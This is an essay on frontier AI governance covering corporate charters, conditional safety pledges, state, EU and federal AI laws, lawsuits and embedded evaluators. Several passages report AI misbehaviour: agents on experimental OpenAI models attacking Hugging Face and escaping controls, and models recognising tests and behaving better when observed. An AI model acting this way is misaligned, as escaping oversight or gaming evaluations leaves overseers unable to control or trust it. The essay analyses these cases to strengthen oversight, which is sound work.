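Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment charged that the April paper was a cover for "regulatory nihilism". He argued that its ideas are such large social changes that they won't happen without a great deal of political work, so OpenAI gives up nothing by publishing them and looks constructive while no rules pass. He suggested that the industry redirect its lobbying and political money towards the agenda. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, called OpenAI "the most interested party" in the debate but thought the paper deserved to be taken seriously as a starting point.

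OpenAI's later support for safety laws is some evidence against Leicht's reading, but donations from its leaders to a candidate who wants to make audits compulsory would be better evidence. Those donations would be a tiny fraction of what the company spends on computing.

Anthropic has funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. It dropped its pledge to pause in the same month, and the two moves together are consistent with its view that only rules for everybody will work. Still, as Charlie Bullock complained, it has endorsed only one federal bill, and a weak one.

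Companies also say different things to investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must file before selling shares to the public, dates from 26 October, between Amodei's two essays on slowing down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds that the core business plan is recursive self-improvement and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. He also concludes that the company won't slow down by itself, beyond admitting embedded evaluators. This doesn't contradict Amodei, who wants a law that covers everyone. But because misleading investors carries legal risk, the filing is probably a better guide than the essays to what Anthropic will do if no law passes.

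Musk endorsed Amodei's call to slow down a few months after he reportedly lobbied against the 90-day draft of the June order.

### Can a company's own charter bind it?

OpenAI's April paper recommends that frontier developers become public benefit corporations with "mission-aligned governance", as Salvaggio quotes it. OpenAI and Anthropic are already public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Directors of an ordinary company owe their duties mainly to its shareholders, while directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a public purpose written in its charter.

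This protects directors who want to be careful. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that Anthropic warns investors it may delay or abandon opportunities for its purpose, even if its share price suffers in the near term. Shareholders will find it hard to sue if it does, but it is about equally hard to sue directors who put profit first. A court will generally accept their decision if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and did not choose something that no sensible person would approve.

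People harmed by a careless decision can't sue over how directors balanced shareholders' interests against the public's. Delaware gives that right only to shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, $2 million in shares is enough when that is less than 2%. At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking in September, 2% is $28 billion, so only a handful of its investors could bring a case. If OpenAI went public, the threshold would drop to $2 million. A pension fund or a wealthy critic could then sue, but would probably lose.

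A company can also give up its status as a benefit corporation. In Delaware, this normally takes the board's approval and a majority of the voting shares. Musk's xAI, a Nevada benefit corporation, dropped the status in 2024 without announcing it, and the public learned of it more than a year later.

#### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began as a charity, which gives state officials a role they don't have at Anthropic. To reorganise its business as a public benefit corporation in October 2025, it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object, and it agreed to conditions. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security questions, the directors may consider only the company's mission, not profit. A safety committee of the Foundation can require safeguards, and it can halt the release of a model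 even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before major changes to its governance.

These are the strongest internal rules at any frontier developer, at least on paper. An attorney general can go to court to protect a charity's purpose, and voters in both states elect theirs, so a publicly elected official outside the company can act if OpenAI breaks the terms. However, the safety committee can halt a release but has no duty to do so, and a court could hardly order it to stop a model because the judge found the risk too high.

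The Foundation's independence is also limited. When the reorganisation took effect, nearly all of its directors sat on the company's board. The terms require at least two directors who don't, including the chair of the safety committee. If the company's board made a reckless decision, most of the people with the authority to remove the board would be members of it.

Another limit on formal power is that a board that can legally remove a chief executive may still be unable to run the company without him. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's charity dismissed Altman, as it was entitled to. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Within five days he was back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

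#### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which had no charity behind it, gave a similar role to a trust. Its prospectus sets out how this will work once the public can buy shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to have five independent trustees, holds a single special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The trustees have no financial interest in the company. They can't dismiss Amodei, but they could install directors who would.

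The seven founders hold another special share through a company of their own. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including elections for the remaining directors, however many shares public investors buy. Each founder who remains gets one vote on how to use the special share. If a simple majority decides, four people will control general shareholder votes at a company that investors expect to be worth more than a trillion dollars.

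Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. He expects the founders to largely run Anthropic until enough of them leave, when the Trust would take over. The arrangement protects the company's mission quite well from outside investors, but much less well if the founders themselves change their minds. Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

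Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the board and the Trust must both approve going ahead with a risky model if the main reason is that competitors' models pose similar risks. The Trust can therefore veto the decision, but the board only has to consult the Trust before changing the policy. The trustees could respond by replacing directors, but that would be a drastic step to take over one clause.

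| Device | Who can sue | Who can remove directors | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders with 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth if the company is listed | Normally the shareholders | The board and a majority of voting shares |
| OpenAI Foundation and the 2025 terms | The same shareholders, and the attorneys general | The Foundation | OpenAI, but it must notify the attorneys general of major changes, and they could go to court |
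| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The same shareholders, over the company's balancing duty | The Trust for most of the board, the founders' majority vote for the rest | Founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, on Mowshowitz's reading |

A company could bind itself more tightly than any of these do. It could write into its charter that it will not release a model above a certain level without an outside reviewer's written approval, and that nobody may remove this clause without the reviewer's consent. Shareholders could then ask a court to stop a release that broke the rule. The judge would only have to check for the reviewer's signature, not assess the danger. As with the windfall clause, somebody independent should have the right to sue. No frontier developer has adopted such a clause, probably because it would have to wait for approval while its competitors didn't.

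### "We will if others do"

A conditional promise is meant to solve this problem. The company commits to stop or to add safeguards if its competitors do the same, so it doesn't risk falling behind. Anthropic put three such commitments in an appendix to the February policy. Version 3.1, which took effect in April, still includes that appendix.

If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a model that could greatly accelerate research, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case, it will match them and delay development until it does. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to copy it, but will not necessarily delay development.

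The first commitment binds Anthropic only while it is ahead. If it stops with a three-month lead, competitors will catch up in about three months, and it may then continue whether or not it has made its case. Amodei says American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so this promise could rarely cause a long delay.

The second condition requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If three competitors all had excellent safeguards, and Anthropic had an independent 80% chance of confirming this for each one, it would confirm all three only 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). With six competitors, the figure falls to 26%. The condition would therefore often fail even if every competitor behaved well, and a single reckless developer would release Anthropic from its promise completely. Anthropic also judges the evidence itself, and admits that it will often lack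 the information to know whether the condition applies.

Conditional promises also leave open who goes first. If every developer promises to wait once the others do, they can all continue at full speed without breaking a promise. Some conditions even allow a company to weaken its safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If several companies have a rule like this, one careless release could weaken safeguards at all of them.

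In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. It suggested that a better-than-even chance of success within two years might be enough to trigger this. Anthropic's leaders could argue that their company has since met this condition, but OpenAI alone decides which projects share its values, and it has never said that one qualifies.

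Companies could avoid some of these failures by signing one agreement that takes effect automatically once every developer on a list has joined. Several American states have a similar agreement to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once the participating states have enough votes to decide a presidential election. No state gives up anything by joining early. The main weakness is that such an agreement can go years without taking effect, as the states' agreement has since 2006.

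Developers would also need two things that the states' agreement lacks: a neutral judge of whether each company is complying and a penalty for breaking the rule. Each company could deposit money that it would lose if the judge found a breach. To deter cheating, the deposit multiplied by the chance of detection must exceed what the company would gain by cheating. If training in secret were worth $20 billion, the deposit would need to exceed $40 billion if inspectors would detect it half the time, or about $22 billion if they would detect it nine times in ten.

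## Which demands does law already enforce, and which could it soon?

California already requires large developers to publish a safety plan, summarise their risk assessments and report certain incidents. New York will require the same from 1 January 2027, and Illinois will add a yearly outside audit in 2028. Only the EU can order a dangerous model off the market, and no AI law in the EU or the US lets an official stop a developer from training a model or using it internally. A company can't withdraw from its legal duties the way Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause. But the American fines are so small that a large developer might sometimes prefer paying them to complying.

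### What the four laws require

The table lists the main safety demands. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois duties and compares them with those of the other two states.

| Demand | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | No duty to publish one | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
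| Risk assessment | Since 2 August 2025 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | In full from 1 January 2028 |
| Incident report | Without undue delay, since 2 August 2025 | Within 15 days, since 1 January 2026 | Within 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 | Within 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 |
| Outside audit | No regular audit, but the European Commission can evaluate a model | No | No | Yearly, from 1 January 2028 |
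| Power to stop a model | Only its sale or supply in the EU, since 2 August 2026 | No | No | No |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Enforcer | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general |

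The EU's strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, regardless of its developer's revenue. The state laws start at 10^26 operations, ten times as many, and apply most of their duties only to companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue.

The state measures also address only very large harms. California's statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, and the Illinois General Assembly's text both define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage.

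A developer covered by these laws has to follow the safety plan it publishes, so a voluntary commitment becomes binding once the company puts it in the plan. But the company writes the plan and can change it. Illinois requires it to publish any material change on its website, with its reasons, within 30 days. A developer that did so could drop a promise to pause without breaking the law.

California's duty to report incidents has a large gap. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or gets hurt. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they attacked Hugging Face in July, so the attack didn't count under that clause. OpenAI might have had to report it under another clause, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but its lawyers could have argued that this clause didn't apply either.

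EU law's duties apply to models that a developer places on the European market, so a model that a company keeps for its own research in San Francisco may not be covered. California does require developers to send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from internal use. To stop a model, the European Commission formally asks the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and can fine the company if it refuses. Models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the EU rules.

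New York nearly enacted a stronger rule. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments Governor Kathy Hochul later negotiated removed the ban.

In September 2026 California addressed AI auditing with SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 grew out of a 2025 proposal for state-approved private bodies to certify AI models at their developers' request. AB 1405 grew out of a proposal to require AI auditors to enrol with the state and stay independent of the companies they audit. Neither proposal would have required frontier developers to hire an auditor, as Illinois will. The California measures could still matter a lot to the Illinois law, which will need qualified auditors by 2028.

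### When paying the fine is cheaper

As with a deposit, the fine multiplied by the chance of detection has to exceed what the company gains by breaking the rule. For a developer with a turnover of $40 billion a year and a one-in-five chance of getting caught, a $1 million state penalty has an expected cost of $200,000, which the company takes in about every two and a half minutes. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.2 billion, with an expected cost of $240 million, 1,200 times as much.

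If a proper risk assessment would delay a new model by a week and cost the company $50 million in profit, the EU fine would deter the company from skipping it, but the state fine wouldn't. If the delay were longer and cost $500 million, neither fine would be enough. The EU could then deter the company without raising its fine by catching 42% of violations instead of 20%. Better detection alone wouldn't work for the state, because the company would pay only $1 million even if it were certain to be caught.

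The state fines are more useful for enforcing duties that are cheap to meet. Writing and publishing a safety plan might cost $500,000 in staff time, and everybody would notice if a large developer didn't have one. Companies also care about their reputations, and a lawsuit by an attorney general is embarrassing however small the fine. And the Commission may seldom impose fines close to its 3% ceiling. Still, a legislature can't expect a $1 million fine to persuade companies to give up hundreds of millions of dollars for safety.

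### When a public promise is a lie

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. Under its usual test, a deceptive statement must be likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects her decisions. If a developer advertised that outside experts had tested whether its model could help someone make bioweapons, and nobody had, the FTC would have a good case.

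OpenAI's promise to give 20% of its computing power to its alignment team would be much harder to enforce under deception law. Few people subscribe to ChatGPT because of how OpenAI allocates its computing power, and breaking a promise doesn't prove that the company was lying when it made the promise. For a first offence, the FTC can usually only order the company to stop, with fines if it disobeys. Deception law also gives companies a reason to promise nothing, since they can't mislead anyone about keeping promises they never made. State laws that require developers to publish a plan fix part of this problem.

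Some states have started to use their own consumer laws against OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Florida sued in June, accusing the company of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety. In September the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the judge had not ruled by mid-November. Eight more states sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want fines and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

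The plaintiffs in these cases ask for much more than deception law usually provides. If a court finds that a company lied about a chatbot's effect on teenagers, it can order the company to stop lying or to protect teenagers. Supervising research on future models would go far beyond either order.

### Harm too large to pay for

Someone injured by an AI system can sue its developer for carelessness under ordinary law. In California, the developer can't argue in its defence that the AI acted on its own. The EU has gone further with new product liability rules for software put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under these rules, a victim has to show that the product was defective, but not that its maker was careless.

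Liability can cover dangers that a regulator overlooks, but a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $1.4 trillion trains a model with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the shareholders can lose at most the value of the company, so their expected loss is only $14 billion. A $30 billion safeguard that removed the danger would therefore be well worth it for the public but not for the shareholders. The shareholders' expected loss would be even smaller if victims couldn't prove which model hurt them or if the courts stopped functioning.

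Insurance would normally discourage risky practices, since insurers check what their customers do and charge more for greater risk. But according to Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Anthropic told investors in November that the entire insurance industry may be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident.

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed a way round this. Courts would add punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have become disasters, so that the company pays for the risk while it still has money. This depends on smaller cases reaching court before a disaster happens. The US Supreme Court has also indicated that punitive damages should rarely be more than nine times the compensation, and the risk of a catastrophe could justify a far higher multiple. So liability seems well worth keeping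 for harms up to perhaps tens of billions of dollars, but it seems a poor substitute for rules that apply before a company trains or releases a system that could do more harm than that.

### Can a court halt development?

On 12 November, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the nonprofits want an immediate injunction barring each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than its current best model. The complaint treats recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence as unlawful practices in themselves, according to *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). As of 13 November, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

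The suit rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and lets a judge order a company to stop. That makes it a sensible choice for plaintiffs who want a halt and no money. But a private plaintiff has to show that it lost money or property because of the practice. California's supreme court decided in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes meet this test by diverting staff time to fight the practice. The nonprofits might meet it the same way, though the companies will contest this.

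Winning would be much harder. The plaintiffs argue that frontier development violates California's public policy on safe AI, but the clearest statement of that policy is SB 53, which the legislature wrote to regulate frontier developers, implying that they are allowed to exist. A judge would also need some way to decide whether a new model was more capable than an old one if, for example, it was better at programming but worse at chemistry. And the order would hold each of the five companies at its current level, so the leader would keep its lead over the other four while developers outside the lawsuit carried on.

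The complaint's best evidence is the executives' own statements. It quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and Altman's 2015 prediction that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. But if a court treats a warning as an admission, every company's lawyers will tell its executives to stop giving warnings.

So courts seem unlikely to order a permanent halt. The suits may still help, because if one gets past the early stages, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question executives under oath.

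### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have done most of the work on a federal law. On 4 June they released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) describes its duties for frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and its provisions on jobs, cybersecurity and research. For three years, the draft would also have displaced state laws on model development.

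In July they introduced a shorter, stricter bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It has three tiers and counts the money over the previous three years.

| Who | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any company that has trained, or started training, a model with over 10^26 operations | Report serious incidents within 72 hours and publish a report with each new model |
| The same, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI | Also publish and follow a safety plan, hire a yearly auditor and register with the government |
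| The same, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI | Also submit to continuing assessment by a licensed organisation |

These tests would cover a heavily funded startup with few sales yet, which the states' $500 million threshold misses. But a laboratory that earned nothing until it had built superintelligence would stay in the bottom tier. An official could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, though the power to lower them would be more useful if, as Anthropic expects, dangerous models will need less computing power as methods improve.

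A new under secretary of commerce would license the assessors, who would have to be independent of the industry, and could revoke a licence if an assessor's methods became obsolete. The assessors would report at least every six months, and would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $2 trillion in benefits and had a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage would be $1 trillion, so the model would pass on a simple reading of the test. Most people would probably want a stricter test for something that could ruin them.

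The strongest part of the bill would let the commerce secretary suspend the training, internal use or release of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". She could issue a provisional order immediately, without warning the developer if there was no time. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and she would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order would last at most 45 days. To continue the suspension, she would have to make a written finding and issue a final order, which would last 90 days and could be renewed with a new finding. A suspension could therefore last up to 135 days before she had to make a second finding.

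Breaking such an order would cost up to $10 million a day. A developer with a turnover of $40 billion could afford that, since it takes in about $110 million a day. But anyone who wilfully broke the order could also go to prison for up to ten years, which executives would probably take more seriously. For breaches of the ordinary duties, the bill sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day. A breach that lasted 180 days could therefore cost $180 million. With a one-in-five chance of detection, the expected cost could be $36 million, 180 times that of a single state penalty.

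This bill requires a report of *loss of control* even if nobody gets hurt. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report once it had good reason to think it had lost control, though it found out only days after the attack. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum critique, complains that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events. Whether that is true, and so whether the government could have ordered OpenAI to stop the model, depends on how a court reads "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk is itself only a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. On a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the disaster can be years away. A judge might instead give "imminent" its everyday meaning, so Congress should settle the point before a court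 has to.

The section would also be the only legal way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model on these grounds. That would rule out the kind of informal pressure that seems to have delayed GPT-5.6, unless the government gave another reason for it.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require developers to maintain ways to suspend or shut down their advanced systems and cut off users (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*). A suspension order does little if the company can't carry it out, so this requirement would complement the FRONTIER Act well. It wouldn't help if a system had copied itself elsewhere, or before anybody noticed a problem. WLRN also lists a proposal by Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler for federal guidelines on tracking and controlling AI agents.

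None of this is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action on the FRONTIER Act since its referral to committee in July, and the bill will almost certainly lapse in January, like Sanders's fund bill. Trahan is already rewriting her bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version that would add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, bringing it closer to what Amodei and OpenAI say they want. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes by the start of December.

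### The fight over pre-emption

Pre-emption of state law has caused more argument than any of the safety duties. A federal law can prevent states from imposing stricter requirements (a ceiling) or set a minimum that states may exceed (a floor).

The industry has long wanted federal law to limit what states can require of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump tried to act without Congress. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy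 Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to do this. EPIC is clearly right about the president, since an executive order isn't a statute. Agencies can sometimes override state law, but only with authority from Congress.

The FRONTIER Act's July text would bar states from going beyond federal requirements on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the target. The bill's text is less clear, because it forbids states to impose "new substantive obligations" but doesn't specify what counts as new. A state could argue that a law from 2025 isn't new. Lawsuits under general laws, such as the San Francisco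 case, could continue.

The bill could also temporarily leave the largest companies with fewer legal duties than they have today. Its ban on state rules has no built-in delay, but developers would have a year to publish their federal safety plans, and the licensed assessments would start even later. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which likes the bill, asked Congress to leave state laws in place until the federal replacements are ready, and it's hard to see a good argument against doing so.

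Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argues for a single national set of AI rules, warning that inconsistent state rules burden small businesses most (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). He may well be right about AI laws in general, since states passed 131 of them in 2025 by his group's count. But his argument is weak against the frontier laws, whose main duties don't apply to small businesses. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three states' laws are similar enough to amount to a national standard already. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours will meet all three states' reporting deadlines.

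A better argument is that catastrophes cross state lines, and that only the federal government has the secret intelligence needed to judge some of them. Trahan accepted pre-emption in June on condition that the federal standard was as strong as possible, and told Hendrix that pre-emption without a standard would just be a moratorium. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to freezing state law even for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI". He has reason to distrust Washington on this, because his own frontier bill died in the Utah Senate after the White House wrote to oppose it (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

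In November Trahan switched to a federal floor, which would let states keep laws that are more protective. California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents would be replaced by a federal 72-hour deadline, but a future state law that let an attorney general stop a training run could survive. It won't always be obvious which of two laws is more protective, since a state might demand faster reports about fewer kinds of incident. Judges would have to decide case by case, which is slow but much better than having no state rules while Congress deliberates.

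### The votes

The November elections gave Democrats at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, by Lau and colleagues' count. The table assumes that every member votes and every Democrat votes yes.

| Step | Senate votes needed | House votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a tax or spending bill under the budget procedure | 51 | 218 | None |
| End debate in the Senate and pass an ordinary bill | 60 | 218 | 4 senators |
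| Override the president's veto | 67 | 290 | 11 senators and 31 representatives |

Winning over four Republican senators seems achievable. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, names three who have already pushed for action on AI: Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn. The Illinois vote is also encouraging, as the state's law passed 110 to 0 in one chamber and 52 to 5 in the other, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). But Illinois Republicans didn't have to vote on the record to override a president of their own party, and Wiblin doubts that two-thirds of Congress would support rules strong enough to matter.

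He suggests putting AI provisions into bills that a president can hardly refuse, such as the annual defence bill. Leaders of both parties in the House already support adding chip export controls to this year's. A president can still veto such a bill, as Trump did in December 2020, but Congress overrode him. The method works best for short, popular provisions like incident reports or money for the government's testing centre. A law that lets an official halt a training run would be much harder to add this way.

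Congress can also hold hearings without the president's signature, and could require executives to testify under oath about what they are training and which safety tests went badly. If Trump vetoes everything else, the states will probably set the strictest American rules until 2029, so it matters a great deal whether a federal bill allows or forbids stricter state rules.

### The economic demands

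OpenAI's economic proposals have advanced much less. Moving taxes from wages to capital, taxing automated labour and rewarding firms that keep their staff would all require new tax legislation. The adaptive safety net would require spending legislation, as would free access to AI if the government pays for it. Nobody appears to have introduced a bill for any of these as OpenAI describes them. The only counterpart to the public wealth fund is Sanders's much larger version. Sanders also introduced a bill in 2024 to make 32 hours the standard week, but it would have changed the overtime rules for most employers, while OpenAI wants voluntary trials.

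These measures would be easier to pass in the Senate than the safety rules. The budget procedure lets a simple majority pass taxes and spending, so Democrats could act alone. With 56 senators, they could send Trump a tax on AI profits next year if they had a bill that specified the rate, though he could veto it. They couldn't use the procedure for safety requirements, because it excludes provisions that affect the budget only incidentally, or to change Social Security.

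## How would anyone check that a developer complies?

A fine deters a developer only if somebody is likely to notice the breach, and nearly all the evidence is inside the company. Anthropic and OpenAI already let outsiders see some of it before September 2026, when both promised much fuller access. Six people from the nonprofit METR now have nearly as much access at Anthropic as the company's own risk staff. OpenAI has signed up more organisations, but for shorter visits and narrower questions. Both companies chose their evaluators, and no law requires either company to keep them.

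### What a checker has to establish

Suppose a law requires developers to test whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon. An inspector would have to establish four things.

| The inspector must establish that the developer | Evidence she needs | Why a public report isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| ran the test | Dated logs from the computers that ran it | Silence can mean no test or an unpublished one |
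| ran it well | The questions, the full answers and a chance to repeat the test | A weak test also finds nothing |
| reported the real result | Internal results to compare with the published ones | The company may leave out the worst ones |
| applies the same standard to unreleased models | A complete list of models and of who uses them | Outsiders may not know the models exist |

Outsiders sometimes cannot even find out whether a developer ran safety tests. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model in December 2025 without mentioning any, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out that nobody could tell whether the company had skipped them or kept the results to itself.

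The quality of a test can depend on a contractor. ComplexDiscovery reported in August that the Israeli firm Irregular had operated the test environments involved in incidents at Anthropic and Meta, and in another involving OpenAI. This doesn't prove that Irregular was at fault, but an inspector who visited only one developer would have missed the connection.

Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California's SB 53 that is separate from its own scaling policy. He takes this as a sign that a company will write one document to satisfy the law and work from another. An inspector would need to compare both documents with what the staff do.

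Unreleased models are the hardest to check, because an inspector can't ask for the test results of a model she has never heard of. She could start from the computing records instead. If the projects she knows about account for 90% of the chip time a company used last month, she can ask what the other 10% was for. A limit based on perplexity would also need this sort of access, since it would apply to models that are still in training.

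On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face by agents running on experimental OpenAI models. According to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI had assured the public it ran such tests under strict controls and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. No court has tested the allegation, but nobody outside the company could have checked the assurance when OpenAI gave it.

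### Why a good test result can mislead

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models and people to tell test transcripts from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Rodriguez reported that OpenAI's Astra recognised about half the time that it was being tested.

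Apollo Research (2026), a nonprofit that tests models for deception, warns that a model that can deceive and recognise tests could look harmless until its developer releases it. Its written reasoning may not mention the test, so reading that reasoning isn't enough. Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to examine and alter what happens inside a model, which requires more access than an ordinary chat window gives. Making tests more realistic also helps. In some programming tests, models have done little better than chance at telling whether the work was real.

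Tests can also contain errors. Gema and colleagues (2025) rechecked 5,700 questions from MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, and estimated that about 6.5% of all its questions contained errors. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked. Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model that scored 95 or more on a test of 100 questions, and the official answers to six of them were wrong. A model that answered every question correctly would score 94 and be exempt from the safeguards.

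So an inspector usually learns more from a bad result than from a good one. A model that gives working instructions for something dangerous clearly has that ability, but a failure to give them could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the test was poor.

### Who has been let in

In September Amodei proposed that embedded evaluators verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. They could check this "at the level of nuts and bolts", in a passage quoted by The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. A week of testing a finished model can reveal a lot about what it does, but an evaluator who works inside the company might also learn that engineers had switched off a monitor because it was slowing down training.

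Anthropic and OpenAI promised such evaluators employee-like access and said they would be free to publish what they found. But two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

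Ten days later Anthropic announced its agreement with METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic has also named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as an evaluator, but Faculty's work is at an early stage.

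On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo, Transluce (which will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests) and Goodfire (which studies the internal workings of models). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes the agreements at length. An earlier pilot at OpenAI involved METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. Soni and Mehraj set out its terms in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

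| Evaluator | People and time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | One researcher each, 21 July to 11 August | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort on site | A broad summary, with no right to disclose what OpenAI had redacted |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, announced in October | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Its own findings, with narrow redactions that it can dispute in public |
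| SecureBio at Anthropic | A review that follows an earlier pilot | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Two reports, in which it can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
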